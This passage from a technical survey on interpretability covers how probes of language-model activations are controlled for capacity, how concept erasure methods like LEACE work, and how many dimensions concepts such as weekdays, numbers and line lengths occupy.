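Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate this kind of memorisation can make a probe. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and almost 40,000 training sentences annotated using a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every context. A probe can succeed at this task on held-out sentences only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy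 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so a linear readout can memorise a lot. The nonlinear probe is far better on the random tags but barely better on the real ones. Accuracy on the real tags alone would therefore give a researcher no reason to prefer either probe.

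To limit a probe's rank, Hewitt and Liang wrote its weight matrix as a product of two narrower matrices, so that all 45 scores depend on ten weighted sums of the activation. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the random ones. A subspace of ten dimensions therefore holds nearly all of what the linear probe used for parts of speech, while the additional dimensions improve accuracy more on the random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, was then the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably make the nonlinear ones more selective.

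Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than the one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess their tags. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

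Low selectivity does not settle whether a representation encodes the concept. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy with a selectivity of −0.7, while a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The simpler bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the syntax. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags and would have counted as the least selective, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. A representation that identifies words already provides everything the random task requires except a lookup table.

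### Information and the effort of extracting it

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the preference for simple probes. They argued that if the goal is to measure how much information a representation has about a concept, the best probe is the most accurate one, because a weaker probe gives a lower estimate. They therefore rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has "just learned the task".

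But they also proved that this goal makes probing pointless, because if different sentences always give different activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about any concept as the sentences themselves. This is the containment reading stated in terms of information. Pimentel and colleagues treated it as a mild assumption that activations are distinct, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a version of it for models such as GPT-2.

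Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that, in practice, probes measure how easily information can be extracted. They trained large nonlinear probes on the language model BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, a table of fixed word vectors that ignores context. For English parts of speech, BERT provided 0.16 bits more than fastText, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag. In six of the languages the estimated gain was zero or negative, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. With limited training data, the information was harder to extract from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should try to define ease of extraction, but did not attempt it themselves.

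*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz that makes the two positions easier to compare. A probe's average loss, in bits, equals the uncertainty about the label, minus the information the representation contains about the label, plus the probe's error in approximating the true probabilities. If every layer's activations determine the input, the first two terms are the same for all layers. Any difference in loss between layers then comes from the probe's error, which reflects how easily the probe can extract the concept.

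*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99. In the online version of the code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with growing blocks until Bob has all the labels. The code is short when the probe can learn the concept from few examples.

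This scheme can't compress Cover's random labellings. The probe has to predict each block of coin flips before Bob receives it and can fit the block only afterwards, so each label takes at least one bit to send on average. Random tags for words allow some compression, because words recur, but much less than real tags. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. On the first layer with context, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000.

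A second version of the code counts the probe's weights directly in the description length and removes unneeded units during training. For the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the last two layers of the probe for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. For ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov found that accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight out of ten probe designs, while code length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. Hewitt and Liang had to tune the size of their probes to separate the two tasks, which is unnecessary with description length.

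*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) changes the definition of information instead. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an opponent who cannot decrypt it. The definition therefore depends on a family V of permitted decoders. The usable information in X about Y is the lowest loss that a decoder in V can achieve without seeing X, minus the lowest loss that one can achieve when it sees X. If V contains all functions, this is ordinary mutual information. With suitable restrictions on V, it becomes R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

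For linear probes, the four XOR activations have zero usable bits about the concept when they have two coordinates, and one bit when the product is added as a third. Computation can therefore create usable information, unlike ordinary information, so a layer can have more usable information than the layer before it. This gives a precise meaning to "the network makes the concept linearly available". However, measuring usable information does not locate the concept in a small subspace, because any linear probe on a subspace is also a linear probe on the whole space, which therefore always has at least as much usable information as any of its subspaces.

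### How recent studies control for capacity

Random labels remain a standard control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline check on a probe, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's method, with one random part of speech per word. Other studies have adapted the labels to different shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly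 chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes scored higher than their within-position controls. The average gap was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, in Llama 3.1 8B.

A weaker control shuffles the labels without keeping any such regularity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole label sequences between inputs, and control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a parity task where real probes exceeded 99.9%. If the test sequences are new, labels like these would reduce a probe of any size to the baseline. The control can reveal a faulty set-up, but it does not measure how much the probe could memorise from recurring inputs. The same limitation probably applies to the control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which assigned a random answer letter to each question in a visual test and reported selectivity above 25 percentage points at one position in the model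 and below 10 at another.

Nonlinear probes need a control most. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 probes with up to 1,024 hidden units per layer and accepted a result only if it also passed the control task. It reports a "memorization fraction" of 0.72 and concludes that, without the control, most probes that had learned their training set would have led to false claims that the model encoded the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) plots accuracy against probe size and repeats the training with random labels and with random activations.

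Experiments can also rule out a probe's capacity as the explanation for its success. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and applies the resulting direction, without further fitting, to a separate dataset. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles labels, predicts the concept from the surface text alone, and compresses the activations to 64 random dimensions. It notes that the compressed activations still contain real information, so they are not a chance baseline. It also keeps entire types of scenario out of the training data, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising a familiar setting.

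### Decoding everything and generalising to new conditions

Neuroscientists use a similar test on brain recordings, with the number of neurons in place of d. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) separated two properties that a single decoding score does not distinguish. Shattering dimensionality is the share of all possible two-way groupings of the experimental conditions that a linear classifier can decode. Cross-condition generalisation is a classifier's accuracy on conditions left out of its training.

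*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses four stimuli, a triangle and a circle in each of red and blue. There are three ways to split them into two pairs: by colour, by shape, or by pairing the red triangle with the blue circle. Suppose the responses form a square, with the red triangle at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0), the blue triangle at (0, 1) and the blue circle at (1, 1). A classifier trained to tell the red shapes apart uses the first coordinate, so it also works on the blue shapes. Similarly, a classifier trained to tell the colours of the triangles apart also works on the circles. The third split is XOR, which no linear classifier can decode from this square.

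Now suppose each stimulus has its own axis, so the four responses are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear classifier can decode all three splits perfectly. But a classifier trained to tell the red shapes apart learns the weights (−1, 1, 0, 0), which give 0 for both blue shapes, so it can only guess which blue shape is which. The responses distinguish the stimuli without representing shape as something that red and blue stimuli share.

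In this second arrangement, decoding shape is not evidence that shape has a special format, because the arbitrary mixed split is just as easy to decode. Likewise, if a linear probe can recover any grouping of a language model's inputs, we should expect it to recover the weekday or grammatical number whether or not the model organises its activations around that concept. Evidence for a special format has to come from a test that arbitrary groupings fail, such as generalisation to new conditions or a comparison with random labels.

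A representation can have a special format and still let a linear classifier decode many groupings. Bernardi and colleagues recorded from monkeys performing a task with several variables and found both properties in the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and simulated networks. Linear classifiers for several variables generalised to conditions they had not been trained on, and many other groupings could still be decoded linearly. In the square example, giving the red triangle and the blue circle a small third coordinate makes the mixed split decodable, and a classifier trained on red shapes still works on blue ones.

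Generalisation can also develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, early in learning, cells that distinguished two contexts when the colours signalling them were blue and green tended not to distinguish them when the colours were pink and khaki. By the end of learning, a classifier trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

A failure to generalise can also be informative. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* trained a classifier to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 when applied to the position of the other prey. A score that far below 0.5 means the activity encodes the other prey's position along a similar axis to the person's own, but in the opposite direction.

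### A definition with a stated tolerance

Lee and colleagues build the limit on decoders into their proposed definition of the hypothesis. Besides the model, the location l in it, the feature and the distribution D of inputs that each claim must name, it fixes a loss function, which scores wrong predictions, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at l if there are a matrix W and a vector of constants b such that the average over D of

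loss(W × activation + b, value of the feature)

is at most ε. A further clause covers whether the model uses the representation, and requires a specified intervention to change the output accordingly.

The definition sets no limit on the rank of W beyond the number of outputs, which limits the rank of any linear probe. Results can still refute a claim that a feature is linearly represented. Suppose the four XOR activations are equally likely and the loss is the share of errors. Every choice of W and b misclassifies at least one of the four, so the loss is at least 0.25. The claim is therefore false for any ε below 0.25.

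The whole space can still qualify if the choice of feature is flexible. Lee and colleagues allow features whose values are vectors, to include studies that predict one activation from another. If the feature is the activation itself, W can be the identity matrix and the loss is zero in every network. Requiring a feature that people can specify without referring to the activations, such as the weekday, excludes this case.

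Lee and colleagues call D an "evaluation dataset" in some places and a distribution in others. If D is a small dataset, their definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose D consists of 4,000 prompts, each with a different 200-digit number, and the activations are in general position in 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, some W and b classify all 4,000 numbers correctly as prime or not prime. Primality would then be linearly represented, with ε = 0, even in a network that cannot test for it. The definition avoids this problem if D is the much larger population from which the prompts come. The researcher then has to estimate the loss on held-out prompts, where the fitted W and b would do no better than guessing from how common primes are.

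If the tolerance ε is too large, a probe can meet it without using the activation. For example, when 95% of the inputs share one value, a probe with W = 0 and a suitable constant is wrong on only 5% of them. The tolerance therefore has to be lower than the loss of the best constant answer, and preferably lower than the loss on a control task.

A claim can pass even with unlimited data and a strict tolerance if the distribution D is narrow. Suppose each input is a template sentence that mentions one of 1,000 cities, with small variations in wording, so that the activations form 1,000 tight clusters. If the cluster centres are in general position in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can recover any division of the cities into two groups, even one decided by coin flips, and it will keep succeeding on new sentences about the same cities. The definition does not require the probe to work on new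 cities, since the same W and b only have to work on average over D. Researchers can add this requirement by training on some cities and testing on others, which would rule out the coin-flip probe but should not rule out a probe for whether a city is in Europe.

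## Limits on the number of dimensions

A probe that still works on new cities shows that a linear function can recover the concept, but not how much of the activation space the concept takes up. Under the subspace version of the hypothesis, the concept takes up only a small part of that space. The limit on its dimension could be the same for every concept, a fraction of d, or one less than the number of values the concept has. It could also be the lowest rank that works, a penalty for each dimension, or a number that the researcher states before the test. All of these need a limited decoder, because an unlimited one can recover everything from a random line.

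Limiting every concept to ten dimensions would give the linear representation hypothesis content, because the hypothesis would be false if the average activations for a concept's values differed in eleven linearly independent ways. But the limit would be arbitrary, since concepts may need different numbers of dimensions. A linear probe needs only one dimension to tell singular verbs from plural ones, while telling 1,000 cities apart could take far more than ten.

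A limit set as a share of d has a different problem, which is that it varies with the size of the network. One per cent of the activation space is 40 dimensions in Mistral 7B and 7 in GPT-2 Small, so an eight-dimensional feature would be within the limit in Mistral 7B but over it in GPT-2 Small, even if both networks encoded it in the same way. The claim also becomes easier to satisfy as networks grow, even though the concepts they represent, such as the seven days of the week, stay the same.

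### One dimension fewer than the number of values

Guerner and colleagues tied the limit to the concept by allowing m − 1 dimensions for a concept with m values. The number comes from the class means, which are the average activations μ₁, …, μₘ of the inputs with each value. If pᵢ is the share of inputs with value i, the overall mean is μ = p₁μ₁ + … + pₘμₘ. It follows that

p₁(μ₁ − μ) + … + pₘ(μₘ − μ) = μ − μ = 0.

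Any one of these m differences therefore follows from the others, so together they span at most m − 1 dimensions, although the means can span m. For example, the means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span all three dimensions. They lie in one affine plane, so their differences span only two.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes depend on these differences. The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are convex. Because the loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss on one class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, no linear probe can do better than the best single answer given for every input. The paper also proves the converse.

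Removing the differences between the class means is therefore enough to make a concept unreadable to linear probes, and this takes at most m − 1 dimensions. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this while changing the activations as little as possible. In a test on the language model BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, it lowered the rank of the activations by 17.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removes far more dimensions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed it in *Null It Out* (2020). It trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. On the same BERT task, 20 rounds lowered the rank by 360, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

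A small example shows why the iterative method removes so much. Let the concept s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be independent noise with mean zero, and let the activation be (s + n, n). The best probe is (1, −1), which cancels the noise and returns s. Projecting out that direction leaves s/2 + n in both coordinates. This still depends on s, so a second round is needed, and it removes everything left. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. LEACE turns (s + n, n) into (n, n), which removes the concept and keeps the noise. As with the cat and happy features, the direction that reads a concept differs from the direction along which the network writes it, and the iterative method removes the reading direction.

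Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of gender removal on word embeddings, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection against linear classifiers by projecting out a single direction, the difference between two means. The number of rounds therefore depends more on the method than on the dimension of gender. After the 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, so gender may remain in a nonlinear form.

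The number of dimensions removed can also affect conclusions about where a network uses a concept. When *LEACE* compared the two methods one layer at a time, the iterative method damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE did so at layer 11. The iterative method removed hundreds of dimensions, so the damage it caused is hard to attribute to the loss of information about parts of speech. LEACE removed only a few dimensions from each layer of LLaMA 7B, but the model's predictions evidently depended on them. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69.

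"Linearly readable" has a narrow meaning in this theorem. The two classes in the XOR example have the same mean, so LEACE would remove nothing, yet a linear probe can classify three of the four points correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the share of errors is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking. Suppose a probe gives every member of group A a score of 0, three-quarters of group B a score of 1, and the rest of group B a score of −3. Both groups average 0, but a random member of B outscores a random member of A 75% of the time.

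The limit of m − 1 dimensions rules out nothing when applied to linear readout. A linear probe's answer depends only on the differences between its m scores, and these depend on at most m − 1 directions, so every successful probe satisfies the limit. The limit can rule out more on the intervention reading, because later layers may use parts of the activation that a linear probe does not need. But it still rules out nothing when m is larger than the number of dimensions in the model. For example, the identity of the current token has about 32,000 possible values in Mistral 7B, which has only 4,096 dimensions. The limit also cannot be applied to a continuous quantity such as temperature, which does not have a finite number of values.

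### The lowest rank that works

Engels and colleagues look for the lowest rank at which their swaps always work, rather than choosing a number in advance. They call the representation multidimensional if that rank is greater than one. This excludes the whole space whenever a smaller subspace works. But the whole space always works, so every concept has a lowest rank that works. Saying that a concept has a minimal subspace is therefore as trivial as saying that it has a subspace, and the claim is informative only if it gives the rank.

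The minimal rank depends on how strict the test is. The definition requires the swap to succeed for every pair of prompts, so a single failure can raise the rank. Researchers usually accept some errors. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) trained a projection together with a nonlinear probe at increasing ranks and took the lowest rank at which accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

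Hernandez and Andreas needed between 4 and 10 dimensions for 45 part-of-speech tags, where m − 1 is 44, depending on the layer of ELMo or BERT. For random tags, they needed between 26 and 256. Because many tags are rare, a probe could fail completely on some of them and still be within the five-point tolerance. The decoder also matters, since linear probes gave slightly worse results. Hernandez and Andreas took this as a sign that the encodings are low-dimensional but nonlinear.

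A low rank also does not always indicate special structure. In a third task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In all five BERT layers tested, the random version of this task needed fewer dimensions than the real one, for example 11 against 20 in the last layer. The researchers suspected that the random version was too easy, since it has only three labels and a nonlinear probe can memorise them. Minimal rank, like accuracy, should therefore be compared with the result on a control task.

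A penalty on each dimension can replace the tolerance. An extra dimension is then worth including only if it improves the result by more than the penalty. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, going from ten dimensions to the full linear probe, which uses at most 44, raised accuracy by 0.2 points on real tags and 7.2 on random ones. With any penalty between about 0.006 and 0.21 points per dimension, the ten-dimensional probe is the better choice for real tags and the full probe for random ones. The description length used by Voita and Titov is a similar penalty, measured in bits, but it applies to the whole probe rather than to each dimension.

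A penalty on the number of dimensions does not rule out any subspace, so it cannot refute a claim by itself. A larger subspace must fit better than a smaller one to be chosen, and how much better depends on the size of the penalty. Description length at least fixes the trade-off between probe complexity and wrong predictions, because it measures both in bits.

### Stating the dimension before the test

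Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a feature must name four things: the changes of coordinates that count as redescription, the space of mathematical objects to which the feature belongs, the procedure that finds the object, and the property claimed for it. The second requirement makes the dimension part of the claim, because a k-dimensional feature belongs to the Grassmannian Gr(k, V), the set of all k-dimensional subspaces of the activation space V.

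For the weekday in Mistral 7B, the object could be a plane, which is a member of Gr(2, V). The procedure could be principal component analysis of the seven class means, and the property could be that swapping the activation's component in this plane changes the model's answer. If the plane fails this test and a three-dimensional subspace passes, the result is a new claim about a member of Gr(3, V), not confirmation of the original, and it needs a new test.

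Yao and colleagues require a claim to state k, but their framework allows k to be chosen after seeing the results. Fixing k beforehand is an additional safeguard that can be combined with any of the other limits. However, it permits any number, including d − 1, so a claim with a stated dimension is refutable but may still rule out very little.

The framework also shows that common ways of counting dimensions depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose the activations vary along two perpendicular axes, with variances 100 and 1. The first axis accounts for about 99% of the variance, so one dimension is enough to capture 95%. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10, both variances become 100 and we need two dimensions. The exact rank is two in both cases and does not change under any invertible linear change of coordinates. But noise usually gives real activations the maximum possible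 rank, so researchers use thresholds instead.

Many such rescalings of the query and key vectors inside attention heads leave the network's output unchanged. The number of dimensions found by applying a variance threshold to these vectors is therefore not a property of the function the network computes.

### How many subspaces fit

The decomposition reading sets its own limit because its subspaces share the d-dimensional activation space. Two subspaces with dimensions k₁ and k₂ have at least k₁ + k₂ − d dimensions in common. In three-dimensional space, for example, two planes through the origin always share a line. If both subspaces have more than d/2 dimensions, they share a direction, so they cannot be nearly orthogonal. If the features can be active together and take any values, no decoder can determine how much each contributed along the shared direction.

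With more than two features, the limit becomes much tighter. Suppose n subspaces each have k dimensions and are δ-orthogonal, so that unit vectors from different ones overlap by at most δ. Let S be the sum of their projection matrices P₁, …, Pₙ. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for a projection it equals the rank, so the trace of S is nk. For any symmetric d × d matrix, the trace of the square is at least the square of the trace divided by d, which gives (nk)²/d here. The trace of S² is also equal to nk plus the traces of all products PᵢPⱼ with i ≠ j. There are n(n − 1) of these, each at most kδ². Combining the two and dividing by nk gives

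nk ≤ d(1 + (n − 1)δ²).

Engels and colleagues suppose there are far more than d features. When n exceeds d, the inequality implies that k is less than dδ² + 1. With δ = 0.1, each feature can have at most 41 dimensions in Mistral 7B (d = 4,096) and 8 in GPT-2 Small (d = 768). If the features differ in dimension, the same argument limits their average dimension. One feature could still fill 1,000 dimensions of Mistral 7B if the others were lines in the remaining 3,096.

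This limit follows from the hypothesis, but it depends on δ, which the hypothesis does not specify. With δ = 0.3, the limit rises from 41 to 369.

Engels and colleagues studied how many subspaces fit when k is small. The bounds in their theorem differ from those their proof arrives at, which are as follows. It is possible to choose at least

(1/k) · exp(C(d/k²)δ²/4)

subspaces of k dimensions that are pairwise δ-orthogonal, and no more than

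exp(C(d − k)δ² log(1/δ)).

The constants C are unspecified and need not be equal. The proof of the lower bound starts with a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors and divides it into groups of k, each of which spans a subspace. A vector in one of these subspaces combines k of the original vectors, so their small overlaps add up. To keep the total below δ, the original overlaps must be about k times smaller than δ. The exponent in the number of available vectors is proportional to the square of the permitted overlap, so it is divided by k².

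For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.1, the lower bound falls quickly:

| Dimensions per feature (k) | dδ²/k² | Guaranteed number if C/4 were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | 10 | about 14,000 |
| 8 | 0.6 | less than 1 |

The true exponent is the middle column times an unknown constant, so the last column is only an illustration. The upper bound's exponent, again without the constant, is about 94 for all three values of k. Engels and colleagues point out the large gap between the two bounds and argue that, if the lower bound is close to the truth, networks are under strong pressure to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible. In that case, each extra dimension a feature uses reduces the number of other features the network can store.

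Each bound is far from the true number in some cases. In 4,096 dimensions, 512 exactly perpendicular subspaces of eight dimensions fit, but the lower bound in the illustration guarantees less than one. At k = 100, the exponent of the upper bound is 92, but the trace inequality allows at most 68 subspaces, and 40 exactly perpendicular ones fit. The proof of the upper bound is also incomplete, because it uses the same expression for the number of vectors that fit into a subspace and for the maximum that could fit.

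Garg and colleagues studied how many dimensions are needed when at most s of n possible one-dimensional features are active at once. Besides the lower bound described earlier, they proved that about s²·log n dimensions are enough for linear readout. The proof gives each feature a random vector with entries ±1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. When d is about s²·log n, any two vectors overlap by less than ε/s, so the s active features together disturb a reading by less than ε.

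We can treat s active k-dimensional features as sk one-dimensional ones. The number of dimensions that is enough for linear readout then grows roughly with k², so moving from lines to planes would multiply it by about four, compared with two for an unrestricted decoder. However, the lower bound does not carry over directly, because its proof assumes that any combination of coordinates can be active, whereas the coordinates of one feature are active together.

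The example of the cat and happy features showed that linear readout does not require perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues prove that the directions can even be nearly parallel. Adding the same long vector to every feature's direction makes them so, but a probe almost perpendicular to that vector can still read each feature. The limit of dδ² + 1 therefore applies to the decomposition reading, which assumes near-orthogonality, but not to every network whose features are linearly readable.

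### Dimensions of known features

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In an early study, *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a linear map from activations to k dimensions so that the squared distances between the mapped words would match the distances in the tree. The map trained on the best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of the links, compared with 59.8% for the strongest baseline, an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors.

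Accuracy stopped improving once the rank k passed 64 or 128, in activation spaces of 768 and 1,024 dimensions. All three models tested needed about the same rank, which is slight evidence against a limit proportional to d. The geometry of trees explains why the rank is this large. If squared distances match the tree exactly, the steps along any two links must be perpendicular, so each link needs its own dimension, and a 50-word sentence has 49 links. A cap of ten dimensions would rule out an exact encoding of the tree for any sentence longer than 11 words.

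Language models can represent numbers in far fewer dimensions than there are values. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a generalised helix. The helix combines a line, along which the position grows with the number, and circles on which numbers repeat with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit coincide. The line uses one function and each circle uses two, for a total of nine functions. The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, however, so the helix spans at most eight dimensions, while the limit m − 1 would allow 99 for these 100 numbers.

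To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one addition problem and replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's reconstruction of a different number. The score of the new correct answer rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation and 6.13 when they used its first nine principal components. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect.

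The nine principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks: dividing by five and rounding down (5.24 against 4.55), multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). The helix accounts well for how the model represents numbers in addition, but other tasks may use structure that the helix doesn't capture. The number of dimensions needed to represent a number therefore depends on which behaviour the subspace has to explain.

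A third case shows how much the answer depends on the test. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, so a single direction is nearly enough to read it out.

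Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Replacing one count's average with another's in only these six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was not.

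They give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is resolution. If 150 counts lie evenly spaced along a ray, either the largest have very long vectors or neighbouring ones are too close to distinguish. On a curve in several dimensions, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart. The second is computation. An attention head can rotate the curve of counts to line up with a similar curve for the line width, shifted by a few characters. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full. If the count and the line width had one dimension each, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

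Using 150 perpendicular directions would solve both problems but waste capacity. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts apart. The number of dimensions this takes depends on the range of values. For the number of characters remaining in the line, which they studied for values below 40, two dimensions capture 92% of the variance.

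| Concept | Measured dimensions | m − 1 | Basis of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 2 | 6 | Circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B |
| Part of speech | 4–10 | 44 | Nonlinear probe within five points of its best accuracy |
| Numbers 0–99 | 8 | 99 | Helix fitted to activations, tested on addition |
| Characters in the line so far | 6 | 149 | 95% of the variance of the class means |
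| Characters remaining | 2 | 39 | 92% of the variance |
| Parse tree of a sentence | 64–128 | no fixed m | Rank at which a linear map stops improving |

### Whether any cap is principled

No single limit fits all these measurements without being arbitrary. A limit of ten would admit every concept in the table except parse trees, but it would be chosen to fit results like these. A limit of m − 1 can be proved, but it is far above most of the measured dimensions, and linear readout can never violate it. The limit of dδ² + 1 follows from the decomposition reading, but it applies only to the average feature and depends on the choice of δ.

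A better way to justify a particular number is to explain what the network has to do with the concept. A cycle needs two dimensions if neighbouring values are to be evenly spaced. A helix needs up to two for each period and one for the line, and a tree needs one for each link. A researcher can use such an explanation to predict the number before measuring anything. If the weekday should take two dimensions because it is a cycle, then swaps in a plane should succeed, swaps along a line should fail, and a plane fitted to the days in random order should do no better than chance. A result that needs three dimensions would count against the explanation, even though three is a small number. The condition of irreducibility addresses the separate question of whether the two dimensions belong together as one feature.

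For most concepts nobody has such an account. There is no obvious number of dimensions for sarcasm or legal language. Researchers can still report how performance changes with rank, alongside the same curve for a control task. In Hernandez and Andreas's part-of-speech results, performance on real tags levels off within ten dimensions, while random tags on the same words usually need more than a hundred.

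## Holding all of the concept and nothing else

Limiting a subspace's dimension restricts its size, but the subspace can still hold information about other things besides the concept. A plane from which a probe recovers the day of the week could also encode which language the text is in. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) requires the region of activation space that represents a concept to be complete, meaning that it holds all the information about the concept, and exclusive, meaning that it holds nothing unrelated to the concept.

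The whole activation space is always complete, but it is not exclusive, because it also holds everything else the layer carries. The origin alone is exclusive but not complete. Enlarging a subspace can only help completeness and can only hurt exclusivity, so requiring both can rule out the whole space without a preset number of dimensions.

A further requirement is that the rest of the activation hold nothing about the concept. Completeness does not guarantee this, because a network can store the same information twice. If the activation is (s, s, n), where s is the concept and n is something else, the first axis is complete and exclusive, but the second axis also holds s.

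### Modularity and compactness

Similar requirements come from research on disentangled representations, which encode separate properties of the input in separate numbers. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) and *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) independently proposed nearly the same criteria. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, a code (a list of numbers that represents an input) is modular if each number carries information about at most one concept. It is compact if only one or a few numbers carry information about each concept. Eastwood and Williams call compactness "completeness", but a compact code need not hold all the information about a concept.

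Suppose a code represents the language of a text (1 for French, 0 for English) and the number of its verb (1 for plural, 0 for singular). The code (language, number, number) is modular, because no entry mixes the two concepts, but it is not fully compact, because verb number takes up two entries. The code (2 × language + number, 0) is compact, because each concept takes up only one entry, but it is not modular, because both concepts share that entry. The shared entry is 0 or 1 for English and 2 or 3 for French, so a threshold between 1 and 2 separates the languages, but no single threshold separates singular (0 and 2) from plural (1 and 3).

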